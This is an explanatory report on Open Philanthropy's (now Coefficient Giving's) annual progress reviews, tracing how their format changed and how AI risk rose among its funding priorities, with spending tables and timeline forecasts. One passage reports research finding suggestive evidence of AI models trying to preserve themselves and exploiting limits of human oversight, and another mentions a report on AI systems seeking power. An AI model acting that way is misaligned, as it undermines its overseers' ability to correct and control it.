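# Open Philanthropy's annual "Our Progress and Plans" reviews and their AI priorities

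## What the annual reviews are and how they are put together

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Every year since 2016, between March and May, its leaders have published a post that reviews the past year's grants and sets out plans for the coming one. The first ten posts are titled "Our Progress in [year] and Plans for [next year]". The eleventh, published in March 2026, is a letter from the chief executive. All eleven discuss risks from advanced artificial intelligence, alongside causes as varied as malaria, prison reform and farmed chicken welfare.

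### The organisation

Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its short list of highly cost-effective global health charities. In 2011 GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, started a joint venture called GiveWell Labs to look for good ways to give in a wider range of fields than GiveWell covered. The venture became the "Open Philanthropy Project" in August 2014 and shortened its name to "Open Philanthropy" in about December 2019, according to a history on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources). It became independent of GiveWell in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

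Good Ventures has supplied most of the money throughout. Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz chose this arrangement instead of hiring their own foundation staff, and that they always meant the research to serve other donors too. By November 2025 the organisation had helped the two of them give away over $4 billion, according to the announcement of its new name (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Berger (2024) noted in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy recommends grants but does not ultimately control how Tuna and Moskovitz distribute their wealth. Tuna and Moskovitz usually follow the advice, but the totals in the reviews are mostly for recommended grants.

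The staff pick causes by three tests, which Coefficient Giving describes as proxies for cost-effectiveness. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, on the reasoning that a dollar does more where less has been spent. Tractability is how much further progress new funding can bring. The causes that pass fall into two portfolios. Global Health and Wellbeing covers global health, farm animal welfare, science and several policy causes. Global Catastrophic Risks covers AI, biosecurity and the training of people to work on both. Open Philanthropy called this second portfolio "Longtermism" until 2023, when it changed the name because, as Berger explained, the staff did not regard AI and engineered pandemics as only long-term issues.

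Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly because of its work for donors other than Good Ventures. Its old programmes became funds that outside donors can join. Each fund now displays its own featured grants, replacing the single central database, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

### Eleven editions and two authors

This report names each edition by its year of publication, so the 2018 edition reviews 2017. Coefficient Giving's blog index gives dates and authors from 2017 onwards. The date of the first edition comes from an older copy of Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* (2016).

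| Published | Year under review | Author | Quotes last year's plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2016 | 2015 | Holden Karnofsky | In footnotes |
| 14 March 2017 | 2016 | Karnofsky | Yes |
| 20 March 2018 | 2017 | Karnofsky | Yes |
| 8 April 2019 | 2018 | Karnofsky | Yes |
| 1 May 2020 | 2019 | Karnofsky | Yes |
| 23 April 2021 | 2020 | Karnofsky | Yes |
| 12 May 2022 | 2021 | Karnofsky and Alexander Berger | On some topics |
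| 10 May 2023 | 2022 | Berger | Yes |
| 27 March 2024 | 2023 | Berger | No |
| 6 March 2025 | 2024 | Berger | No |
| 12 March 2026 | 2025 | Berger | No |

Karnofsky and Berger founded GiveWell Labs together. Karnofsky ran the organisation alone until June 2021, when Berger became co-CEO and took charge of Global Health and Wellbeing while Karnofsky kept the Longtermism portfolio. This is why both of them signed the review in 2022. On 8 March 2023 Karnofsky went on leave to explore working directly on AI safety, and Berger became sole CEO that July. Berger, who wrote the later reviews, therefore came from the side of the organisation that did not handle AI.

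### Quoting the plan and reporting the outcome

The first edition, *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, had no single earlier plan to review, because Open Philanthropy had spread its 2015 goals over several posts and set them six months at a time. Karnofsky summarised those goals, put the original wording in footnotes, described the results and ended with plans for 2016. He checked progress against those plans in the next edition, and the method then stayed much the same for years. He went through the previous plan heading by heading, quoted the relevant passage under the words "Last year, we wrote", and stated what had happened. He then set out new plans in a closing section.

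In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky guessed that four causes with full-time staff (AI risk, biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare) would together account for "around $70-90 million in recommendations" in 2017. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, he quoted the guess and reported a total of about $95 million, slightly above his range, with a rough figure for each cause. Almost a third of that total was a single $30 million grant to the AI company OpenAI, without which it would have fallen below the range. Karnofsky did not mention whether he already had that grant in view when he made the guess. He had not tried to forecast each cause separately because he did not know what opportunities would turn up, and so found it hard to tell whether any given cause would go up or down.

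He was more cautious about the overall total for 2017. He guessed it would be at least $100 million, but said a fall from 2016 would not surprise him and anything under $80 million would be "quite surprising". The actual total was well over $100 million.

The method also exposed failures. Open Philanthropy had hoped to separate from GiveWell by the end of 2016. In the 2017 edition, Karnofsky quoted that hope, said the separation had proved more complex than anticipated, and moved the date to mid-2017, a deadline the organisation met. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, he compared an earlier goal for in-house research on debatable beliefs with the result and called the work "significantly more challenging than expected".

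This kind of check became less useful as the spending plans got vaguer. From the 2018 edition on, Karnofsky gave minimums instead of a range. They were "well over $100 million" across six causes for 2018 and again for 2019, then "over $200 million" for 2020 and for 2021, with GiveWell's charities now included. Open Philanthropy exceeded every minimum, and in 2021 it recommended more than $400 million, twice the minimum. Only something like a collapse in giving would have caused it to miss these targets. Karnofsky also left out how the money would be divided among the causes, so readers could not use the targets to tell whether AI had received more or less than planned.

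### From scored plans to a personal letter

The format loosened in stages. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, by Karnofsky and Berger, dropped the separate closing list and attached short plans to individual topics such as grantmaking and hiring. It quoted the previous year's plan on only two subjects. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* went back to quoting the previous plan under most headings. The year before, he and Karnofsky had aimed to roughly double grant recommendations in 2022 and triple them by 2025. Recommendations rose about 60% in 2022, from roughly $400 million to over $650 million. Berger attributed the shortfall to a stock market decline, which had shrunk the available assets and led staff to adjust the cost-effectiveness bar (the minimum good per dollar expected of a grant) in global health and wellbeing. He also withdrew any definite goal for 2024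 and 2025.

That was the last edition to quote an old plan, so the format changed between May 2023 and March 2024. The change of author cannot fully explain this, since Berger had just written an edition in the old format. He commented that there seemed to be more to share that year. Available assets had halved and then partly recovered, FTX (the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a large funder of the same fields) had collapsed, and Karnofsky had stepped down. The previous spring's list of plans may have seemed a poor way to organize an account of these events.

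In its place Berger gave updates on each programme, an account of how the organisation had revised its priorities, and a section headed "Some lessons learned", in which he was unusually frank. Staff had considered lead poisoning as a possible cause since 2019 and had a commissioned report on it in 2021, but took another two and a half years to start in earnest. Berger regretted not objecting to a grant for Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford that critics later mocked as a castle for effective altruists. He also thought he had hired too slowly on the catastrophic-risk side, where grantmaking grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the number of programme staff only doubled. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) followed the same pattern, with "thematic updates" on leadership, partnerships and AI. In it, Berger judged that spending on technical AI safety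 research had grown too slowly.

Readers learned about the delay in working on lead from the newer form of the review. The old comparison of plans and outcomes would have missed it, because no earlier edition had promised that work. But the reviews no longer routinely make that comparison. Berger had expected to recommend over $700 million in 2023, and the next edition opens with annual giving of more than $750 million, but readers have to find the first number and compare the two themselves. For other plans, the next edition reports no result. In 2024 Berger announced an aim to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if good enough opportunities appeared. A year later he gave no figure for progress toward that aim.

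The 2026 edition moved further in the same direction. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger described the text as "a more personal reflection", told readers that he thought the team had "crushed it", and listed the organisation's biggest wins since its founding. He also reported what the team had done about the slow start in technical AI safety that he had admitted the year before. The reviews still follow up on earlier plans, but the author now chooses which ones. The organisation as a whole had also become more selective about what it publishes. In its early days it released notes on nearly every conversation with an expert, but Coefficient Giving said in 2025 that "that kind of radical transparency didn't scale well".

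### What happened to impact evaluation

Even in the strictest reviews, Open Philanthropy mostly checked whether it had done what it set out to do, such as recommending a certain amount of money, hiring a certain number of people or finishing a report. It is harder to judge whether the grants did any good. Karnofsky could point to signs of impact in a few causes. For example, he credited a grantee with a large part in an Illinois bill that the grantee expected to cut the state's prison population by about 3,000. On AI, he wrote in 2017 that the time horizon was very long and that he could not yet name any tangible impact. In 2025, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants are less illuminating when the goal is to reduce the probability of catastrophe, and that its staff rely on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison.

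Open Philanthropy first assumed that it would publish an in-depth review of every grant. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, explained why it gave that up. The organisation practises "hits-based giving", which means backing many long shots in the hope that a few succeed enormously. If a grant with a 50% chance of success fails, the failure alone is no reason to rethink how to give. Staff would therefore hold light check-ins, generally a phone call about every six months, and publish what they learned only when it was especially informative. This argument is reasonable for single grants but does not extend to a whole portfolio, where any hits should be visible.

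Portfolio reviews were the next step. Eleven days after Davis's post, Karnofsky reported that staff had completed internal reviews of impact and lessons for farm animal welfare and AI, and that public summaries might follow. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, he mentioned further internal reviews for criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, which had no public summaries yet. He also announced an impact evaluation function under Morgan Davis, which would assess such reviews with some independence from the teams that wrote them. He hoped to understand at least one or two portfolios much better by 2020.

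The 2020 edition reported one major case study from the impact evaluation work. Karnofsky explained that the study was internal because much of the material came from frank conversations with grantees and was unsuitable for publication. The staff still had no repeatable process. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky then reported that Open Philanthropy had "temporarily deprioritized" the work because of personnel changes and because it now cared more about finding new causes. He expected to resume the work but not to make significant progress in 2021. The 2022 edition has no section on impact evaluation, though Karnofsky and Berger mentioned a new internal review of the housing grants and an outside check they had commissioned of that review.

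Open Philanthropy does not announce a public summary of the AI portfolio review in any later edition. In July 2022, Magnuson, an outsider, searched Open Philanthropy's website and the EA Forum for a related document, an in-depth review of its OpenAI grant, and found nothing (Magnuson 2022, *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*). Magnuson recalled that Open Philanthropy had written in March 2017, the same month as Karnofsky's $70-90 million guess, that it planned to do this review when the grant ended.

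The nearest thing to a published evaluation is Open Philanthropy's 2019 post *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, which covers other causes. It came with partly redacted estimates for 33 grants in US policy and science, worth $73 million. Only eight were expected to produce benefits worth at least 1,000 times their cost, roughly the level of GiveWell's best unfunded opportunities. Staff made these forecasts before the grants, and the post warns that they are probably too optimistic because programme officers estimated the benefits of grants they already favoured.

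For AI, Berger's 2026 letter used a different kind of evidence, the growth of grantees. His main example is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that received its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some students. It now takes around 100 people at a time and, by its own count, over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger disclosed that his wife had recently joined the MATS staff. The figure measures how many people entered the field, an intermediate goal.

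## Why AI risk rose among the priorities

AI became a top priority before Open Philanthropy had given much money to it. In the 2016 edition, Karnofsky called it "a major priority for 2016" and described the commitment in terms of staff time. Daniel Dewey would work on it full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, generalists whose other work included choosing causes, would also put in significant time. Karnofsky hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but he set no such figure for AI. He thought the total for AI could be large, but said the main goal was to lay the groundwork for later grants.

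He believed that AI was unusually important, neglected and tractable, and that good work on it would take more time than one specialist had. He also warned of "major opportunity costs", since staff would have less capacity to choose other causes, refine cost-effectiveness estimates and improve how they wrote up grants. He set no target for scientific research that year, partly because AI was taking up senior generalists' time.

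In the 2017 edition, Karnofsky reported that the AI work had not required staff to cut or suspend any other top-priority work. But he also said that staff had spent less time than anticipated on cost-effectiveness and similar projects, and that Open Philanthropy still had no focus areas in science. He did not attribute these shortfalls to the AI work, and the separation from GiveWell had also taken a lot of time.

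### The estimate behind the decision

A week after the 2016 edition appeared, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the forecast on which much of the decision rested. He defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. To make this easier to judge, he added a more detailed definition that a system could meet in any of these ways:

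- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It could itself be the main driver of such a transition, for example as a surveillance or weapons technology.

"Transformative AI" is a broader category than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. A system that surpassed people only in a few important sciences could still be transformative, so the forecast could come true in more ways.

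Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support this figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He wrote that without this view, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but he would not have ranked it so high.

Karnofsky acknowledged that he had limited evidence for this view. In the survey he considered most useful, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2024. He suspected that respondents had answered without much thought and that people who take part in such surveys are unusually enthusiastic about AI. He gave more weight to long technical conversations with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three friends who were early-career AI researchers. He acknowledged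 that they were not a representative sample and that he could not expect to convince readers, since most of his evidence was undocumented. Open Philanthropy later called the view "very contentious".

In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger summed up the early reasoning for acting on transformative AI as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". If there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will bring about another industrial revolution, a small improvement in how it goes could be worth more than a sure gain elsewhere. But this also depends on whether grants can produce that improvement, which the 10% estimate doesn't measure. In 2017 Karnofsky could not yet point to any tangible impact.

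In their 2025 essay *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Emily Oehlsen, now the organisation's president, recalled that staff at the time did not know whether some interventions would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might have increased it by shifting AI development to less careful countries. Staff therefore funded academic research, policy institutes and training, and gave grantees a lot of freedom.

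### Money in reserve while staff studied timelines

Between 2018 and 2021, Open Philanthropy avoided large spending increases while it tried to decide how to divide its money. In the 2019 edition, Karnofsky quoted his question from a year earlier about whether staff should expand the budgets of causes with near-term benefits or hold money in reserve for "long-termist" work, which aims to improve the long-run future and includes work on AI. He tentatively expected to recommend large allocations to long-termist work, but it had fewer projects ready to fund. During 2018, staff decided to err on the side of holding more in reserve.

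Flat budgets in these years are weak evidence of how much Open Philanthropy cared about AI, because some of the money it did not spend on prison reform or chicken welfare was money it thought it might later want for AI. In the 2020 edition, Karnofsky repeated an earlier statement that staff were "reasonably likely" to recommend more than half of all available capital for long-term causes. He meant how the whole fortune would eventually be divided, and in the same passage he predicted a significant rise in annual near-term giving. Through 2022, only about 30% of funding had gone to the longtermist side, according to Berger in the 2023 edition.

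In the 2019 edition, Karnofsky announced "worldview investigations". Researchers would identify debatable views that drove the choice of causes, work through the arguments for and against them, and publish material that outsiders could criticise. His example of such a view was the claim that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. This belief was part of the reason Open Philanthropy had made AI a major priority three years earlier.

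The team started with several questions about AI. Each took longer than expected, and by the 2020 edition the team was working only on whether there was a strong case that transformative AI was reasonably likely within the next couple of decades. In the 2021 edition, Karnofsky listed the results, which Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* describes in more detail. Joseph Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computing power it takes to match a human brain. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model that could automate the hardest and most consequential human tasks. She then estimated when better algorithms, cheaper computing and bigger budgets would let a company or government afford it. Tom Davidson reasoned from how other technologies had developed, leaving aside the technical questions about AI. David Roodman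 modelled past and future economic growth, work that Karnofsky thought might help inform later funding priorities.

In the 2021 edition, Karnofsky did not state the reports' conclusions or say whether they had changed his estimate of 10%. The reports also did not settle how dangerous transformative AI would be, and he gave the team the next task of assessing the risks more thoroughly. A year later, Karnofsky and Berger listed a draft report by Carlsmith on whether AI systems might seek power over humans and cause an existential catastrophe, and one by Davidson on whether AI could greatly speed up economic growth. Davidson found it plausible that by 2100 growth could be ten times the rate in the richest countries since 1900, which was roughly 2% a year. None of these reports was an official position. Coefficient Giving has said that it has no institutional view on AI and that its staff often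 disagree.

The 2022 edition added no new argument for favouring AI, and its plan to double total giving covered all causes. The 2023 edition returned to the question of how to divide the money. Berger explained that a shortage of good projects had been the main limit on longtermist spending, and that longtermist fields could now productively absorb more. But because available assets had halved in 2022, more money for one portfolio meant less for the other. He promised an updated "house view" on the division by the end of 2023.

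### The 2024 case for moving money

The review ended in a recommendation to Tuna and Moskovitz that covered the whole Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio, so biosecurity stood to gain as well as AI. In the 2024 edition, Berger explained the recommendation by pointing to the fall in assets, the collapse of FTX and the surge of interest in AI.

In March 2024, assets were still about 25% below their level at the end of 2021. This was one reason staff had roughly doubled the cost-effectiveness bar for health and wellbeing. Each dollar now had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or roughly one extra year of healthy life for every $50. Berger argued that a shortage of money should affect health more than catastrophic risks, because health projects are more similar in cost-effectiveness and cluster near the bar.

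As a hypothetical example, suppose ten health projects return between 1,200 and 2,200 units of good per dollar, while ten AI projects each return either 10,000 or 100. If the funding bar rises from 1,000 to 2,000, most of the health projects no longer qualify, but the same AI projects qualify as before.

The argument assumes that staff can tell which AI projects are excellent. Their estimates for AI are much rougher than those for malaria nets, and some of the apparent spread may be due to error. The argument also implies that health should gain most when money becomes plentiful again. Something like this has since happened. Coefficient Giving reported in December 2025 that Good Ventures' assets had risen roughly 50% since the end of 2023. In 2026 it lowered its bar from 2,000 back to 1,000, according to the EA Forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. It also raised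 that year's allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, as it announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

**The collapse of FTX.** Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had expected the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the exchange's founder, to eventually give tens of billions of dollars to these fields, a prediction he called very wrong in hindsight. FTX's collapse cut the expected future funding for the field by more than half. Staff assume that returns to funding are logarithmic when they lack clear data. If a field has funding *x*, the total good it does is *k* ln *x*, where *k* is a constant, and an extra dollar adds about *k*/*x*. Halving *x* therefore doubles the good the next dollar does.

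For example, if a field's expected funding is $200 million, another $1 million adds *k* ln(201/200), or about 0.005*k*. If its expected funding is only $100 million, the same $1 million adds *k* ln(101/100), or about 0.01*k*.

The direction of this result is fairly reliable if funders take the best opportunities first, but its size depends on the assumed curve. If the value of an extra dollar fell with the square root of funding, halving the funding would raise that value by only about 41%. If it fell with the square of funding, the value would quadruple. Most of the lost money had also only been forecast. Staff can't tell from a doubling alone whether AI grants now beat health grants, since that depends on how good they were to begin with.

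As interest in AI surged, Berger reassessed AI risk on the organisation's three criteria of neglectedness, tractability and importance. The risk now received plenty of public attention, but he still saw little philanthropic funding for it beyond Open Philanthropy's. The work looked more tractable because governments were drafting laws, holding high-level meetings and setting up AI safety institutes. On importance, he noted that some colleagues had already thought AI breakthroughs highly likely and were less surprised by them. Berger now thought AI would change the world more than he had previously expected, so he put more weight on avoiding bad outcomes.

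For this reason, Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks. Staff had raised the funding bar for this portfolio after FTX collapsed, to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some earlier funding, and they decided to keep it there even as spending grew. That is hard to do in a field where one funder supplies much of the money, because by the same logarithmic rule, doubling that funder's spending pushes returns back down.

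New opportunities could offset this. Berger estimated that the set of projects above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, though there were early signs of a slowdown. If growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move money to other causes, and it had not decided which. Berger expected to revisit the whole allocation before the end of 2026.

### Setbacks in policy and progress in research

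The political part of this case weakened within a year. In the 2025 edition, Berger reported that governments had shown less interest in AI safety in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers to assess risks before deployment. A much-discussed series of forums in the US Senate led to no meaningful legislation. A well-organised lobby against safety regulation emerged, and France made safety a minor topic at the international summit it hosted in early 2025.

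Berger had not predicted such a strong reaction. He thought some opposition was easy to explain, given the money and national interests at stake and the lack of any large public harm from AI so far. He also wondered whether safety advocates had made "avoidable oversteps". The original California bill, for instance, seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents. He left the question open, and it is hard to settle because the economic stakes were rising at the same time as the advocacy.

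Berger was much more optimistic about technical research. For years, researchers had mostly had to reason about dangerous behaviour in systems that did not yet exist. Now they could look for it in real ones, and had found suggestive but not conclusive evidence of models trying to preserve themselves and exploiting the limits of human oversight. He expected the returns to this research to keep growing, because more capable models would let researchers test more predictions and try out countermeasures. Spending had grown slowly partly because earlier grants had produced disappointing returns, and he thought staff had been late to notice that the situation had changed.

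Berger and Oehlsen gave a broader account in their essay, citing faster progress in AI, more agreement among experts and company leaders about the worst risks, and AI's growing role in competition between the United States and China. They argued that companies have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety, which leaves a gap for philanthropy. They wrote that the 2016 estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 had "felt very bold at the time", but that in retrospect some of their early views looked accurate or even conservative. When the essay appeared, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put the arrival of artificial general intelligence in June 2033.

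Shorter timelines raised the question of whether Open Philanthropy should advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster. The 2024 review had not settled this, and in the 2025 edition Berger called it "a central (and open) question." He wrote that the answer would depend largely on whether staff could find projects that would use the money quickly and well.

### Berger's change of mind

In the 2026 letter, published by Coefficient Giving, Berger described his views more fully than before. At first he had doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought, and he changed his mind slowly. At the start of each of the last few years, he had accepted that AI progress might continue but on some level had expected it to slow down. He still expected this around the time of the 2024 edition, when he was already writing that recent advances had raised his assessment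 of the stakes.

By March 2026 he regarded continued fast progress as the default. People who expected artificial general intelligence soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He cited measurements by the research organisation METR of the length of software tasks that AI models can complete half the time, and noted that METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the models. He added in a footnote that expecting a trend to continue because it has so far is the kind of thinking that can drive bubbles.

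Even with his new view, he described a "diversified approach" that did not depend entirely on transformative AI arriving early. He had no single theory of how to make AI go well and preferred work that would be useful in many different futures. Claire Zabel was also building a team to prepare for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive very soon. The organisation had lost much of its own expertise on AI timelines when Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson, who wrote most of the timelines reports, left in 2025. Berger named rebuilding an AI research team as a possible priority.

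He also warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Staff could quickly give more to existing grantees, or they could help start new organisations, which takes far more work per dollar at first but may achieve more later. Where the two conflicted, he preferred longer-term growth. A Coefficient grantmaker described the same shift that May in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. As the team's timelines shortened, it was putting more effort into finding founders for projects that nobody had applied to run.

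The warning turned out to be too cautious. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced that AI commitments were on track to more than double that year. The author, who leads grantmaking on both causes, gave shorter timelines as one reason, citing rapid progress in AI capabilities, AI companies' revenue growth and their own daily use of AI. But the author thought most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI were a long way off.

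The other reason was an expected wave of new donors. Smith reported an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and Berger told him that this might mean around $40 billion of giving a year. In 2024, Open Philanthropy had argued that a dollar would do more good because it expected less money in the field. By the same reasoning, the additional money it now expected would make later dollars do less good. Coefficient Giving took this as a reason to spend sooner, since organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use large sums well. The argument again relies on forecasting other people's giving, which had gone badly wrong with FTX, and Coefficient Giving concedes in its post that nobody knows how much money will come or when.

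The same expectation also led Coefficient Giving to spend more on other causes. Its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), published that same month, announced a significant acceleration in giving across that portfolio for 2026 and 2027.

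## The AI spending figures and what they count

Four of the eleven editions contain a yearly total for AI spending. The 2016 and 2017 totals cover the whole AI programme, while the 2024 and 2025 totals cover only technical safety research. For the six years in between, Karnofsky and Berger named some of the AI grants but gave no total.

Berger's review of 2024 also gives no figure for total giving that year, so the table uses Open Philanthropy's *Press Kit* figure of more than $640 million across over 800 grants. The 2015 total comes from the 2017 edition.

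| Year reviewed | Total giving | AI figure | What the AI figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Under $20 million | No total | The edition mentions one grant of $1.2 million |
| 2016 | Over $100 million, plus $50 million to GiveWell's charities | About $11 million | Whole AI programme |
| 2017 | Well over $100 million, plus about $90 million through GiveWell | About $40 million | Whole AI programme, including $30 million to OpenAI |
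| 2018 | Well over $100 million, plus about $70 million through GiveWell | No total | |
| 2019 | Over $200 million, GiveWell included | No total | |
| 2020 | Over $200 million | No total | |
| 2021 | Over $400 million | No total | |
| 2022 | Over $650 million | No total | |
| 2023 | Over $750 million | No total | |
| 2024 | Over $640 million | Roughly $50 million, later restated as $46 million | Technical AI safety only |
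| 2025 | Over $1 billion | $157 million | Technical AI safety only, across more than 200 grants |

Outsiders would find it hard to fill in the missing years. The old grants database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. *AI safety funder bulletin*, an EA Forum post, uses the public grants listed on the fund pages that replaced the database, and its compiler does not know the total of the non-public grants.

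Berger put the longtermist portfolio at about 30% of funding through 2022, which gives a rough ceiling on AI spending. The table's totals for 2015 to 2022 add up to about $2 billion, so the portfolio would have received around $600 million. AI had received about $50 million of this by the end of 2017, so it can have received at most about $550 million in the next five years. The true figure must be lower, because the portfolio also funded biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. However, most of the totals are minimums, so the ceiling could be somewhat higher.

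### The OpenAI grant and the early shares

About half of the AI money in 2016 was a single grant of $5.56 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Karnofsky also listed $2.4 million for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, about $2 million for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and $500,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

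In 2017 the OpenAI grant accounted for three-quarters of the programme's spending. Another $6.5 million went to three grants for technical safety research, according to Karnofsky. Excluding the OpenAI grant, the programme spent about $10 million, slightly less than the year before.

AI's share of all giving in 2017 depends on whether this grant is included and on which other grants count towards the total. Karnofsky's figures for each cause add up to about $140 million without GiveWell's charities and incubation grants, or about $230 million with them. The last column below excludes the $30 million grant from both the AI figure and the total.

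| AI as a share of 2017 giving to | With OpenAI | Without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The four causes with full-time staff | 42% | 15% |
| All causes outside GiveWell | 28% | 9% |
| All causes, GiveWell included | 17% | 5% |

Karnofsky rounded his figures, so the shares without OpenAI could be off by a couple of percentage points. They are still worth comparing with 2016, when AI received about 16% of the money for the same four causes. Excluding the very large OpenAI grant, AI's share hardly changed in the programme's second year.

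### Why the figures do not form one series

Of the four AI spending figures ($11 million, $40 million, $46 million and $157 million), the later ones leave out work to bring people into the field, as well as AI governance and policy, which has its own team and issued its own request for proposals in 2024. Plotting all four on one line therefore makes it look as if AI spending barely grew between 2017 and 2024.

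In September 2026, Coefficient Giving published a broader measure of its AI commitments that covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The totals were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Even this measure may leave out part of the AI programme, since its description does not mention policy. But it suggests that the technical figure covered only about a quarter of AI funding in 2024 and under half in 2025.

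Open Philanthropy counted the full $30 million OpenAI grant in its 2017 total, though the grant was meant to last three years. If it had counted $10 million a year, the AI total for 2017 would have been about $20 million, and the totals for 2018 and 2019 would each have been $10 million higher.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, received a five-year starting grant. Karnofsky named it as the largest AI recommendation of 2018. In the next year's review, he called it the largest recommendation of 2019 but explained that he had already included it in the 2018 review. He gave no amount in either review. Someone who combines the reviews with a list of grants by date could count the grant twice or miss it.

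The word "recommended" also adds some uncertainty. Karnofsky explained in the 2017 edition that a grant counted as recommended once a staff member had proposed it and he and Tuna had approved it, often before the grant agreement and final checks. At that time, finalising and announcing a grant could take months. By 2019 the median time from recommendation to payment was 13 days, so fewer grants would have been recommended in one year and paid in the next.

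Open Philanthropy also funds AI work through a separate capacity-building programme for catastrophic risks, which pays for much of the training of AI safety researchers. In 2024 that programme issued a request for proposals specifically about transformative AI. Deciding which grants to count under AI has always been a matter of judgement. In 2016 Karnofsky classified the grants to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute under AI instead of effective altruism. Together they made up over a fifth of that year's AI figure.

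More recently, the health portfolio has expanded to include AI. In 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $10-30 million for work to help AI advances improve health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). It would be reasonable to leave this funding out of a total for AI safety, but not out of a total for everything Coefficient Giving spends because of AI.

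In 2024, about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed came from funders other than Good Ventures. Berger warned that this was making the grants database a less accurate picture of the organization's work. Funding from these other donors more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million. Many of them choose their own causes, so AI's share of total giving is now a weaker guide to the staff's own priorities.

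### Why the money came late

Although Karnofsky had made AI a major priority for 2016, it received the least funding that year of the four causes with full-time staff. Biosecurity received about $21 million, criminal justice reform about $20 million and farm animal welfare about $15 million. AI would have come last again in 2017 without the OpenAI grant. Karnofsky had set no spending target for AI.

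Grantmaking on catastrophic risks rose sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while programme staff only doubled, so each staff member handled on average over three and a half times as much money. Total giving roughly tripled over the same period, so the share going to catastrophic risks at least doubled. Berger did not say whether his 2019 figure included the CSET grant. If he left it out, the growth looks larger than it would with the grant included.

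The growth did not continue in 2023. Early that year Open Philanthropy lifted a pause on new commitments in the portfolio, but Berger reported that grantmaking "hasn't increased much yet" because the expansion had mainly gone into staffing. He worried that the new hires would be too junior and planned to look for more senior people.

Ajeya Cotra had managed Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants but decided in 2024 to focus on tracking AI capabilities and preparing for the early arrival of transformative AI. Open Philanthropy looked for a senior outsider with extensive technical experience, found nobody, and gave the portfolio to Peter Favaloro late in the year. About $25 million, roughly half of what the organisation committed to technical safety in 2024, went to better tests of what AI agents can do.

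In the 2025 edition, Berger called this rate of spending "too slow" and blamed both the disappointing earlier grants and the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people. If the earlier research really had achieved little, holding back made sense until something changed, and the mistake was noticing the change late. But if good projects were waiting and nobody had time to assess them, the delay did harm from the start. Berger did not say how much each factor had contributed.

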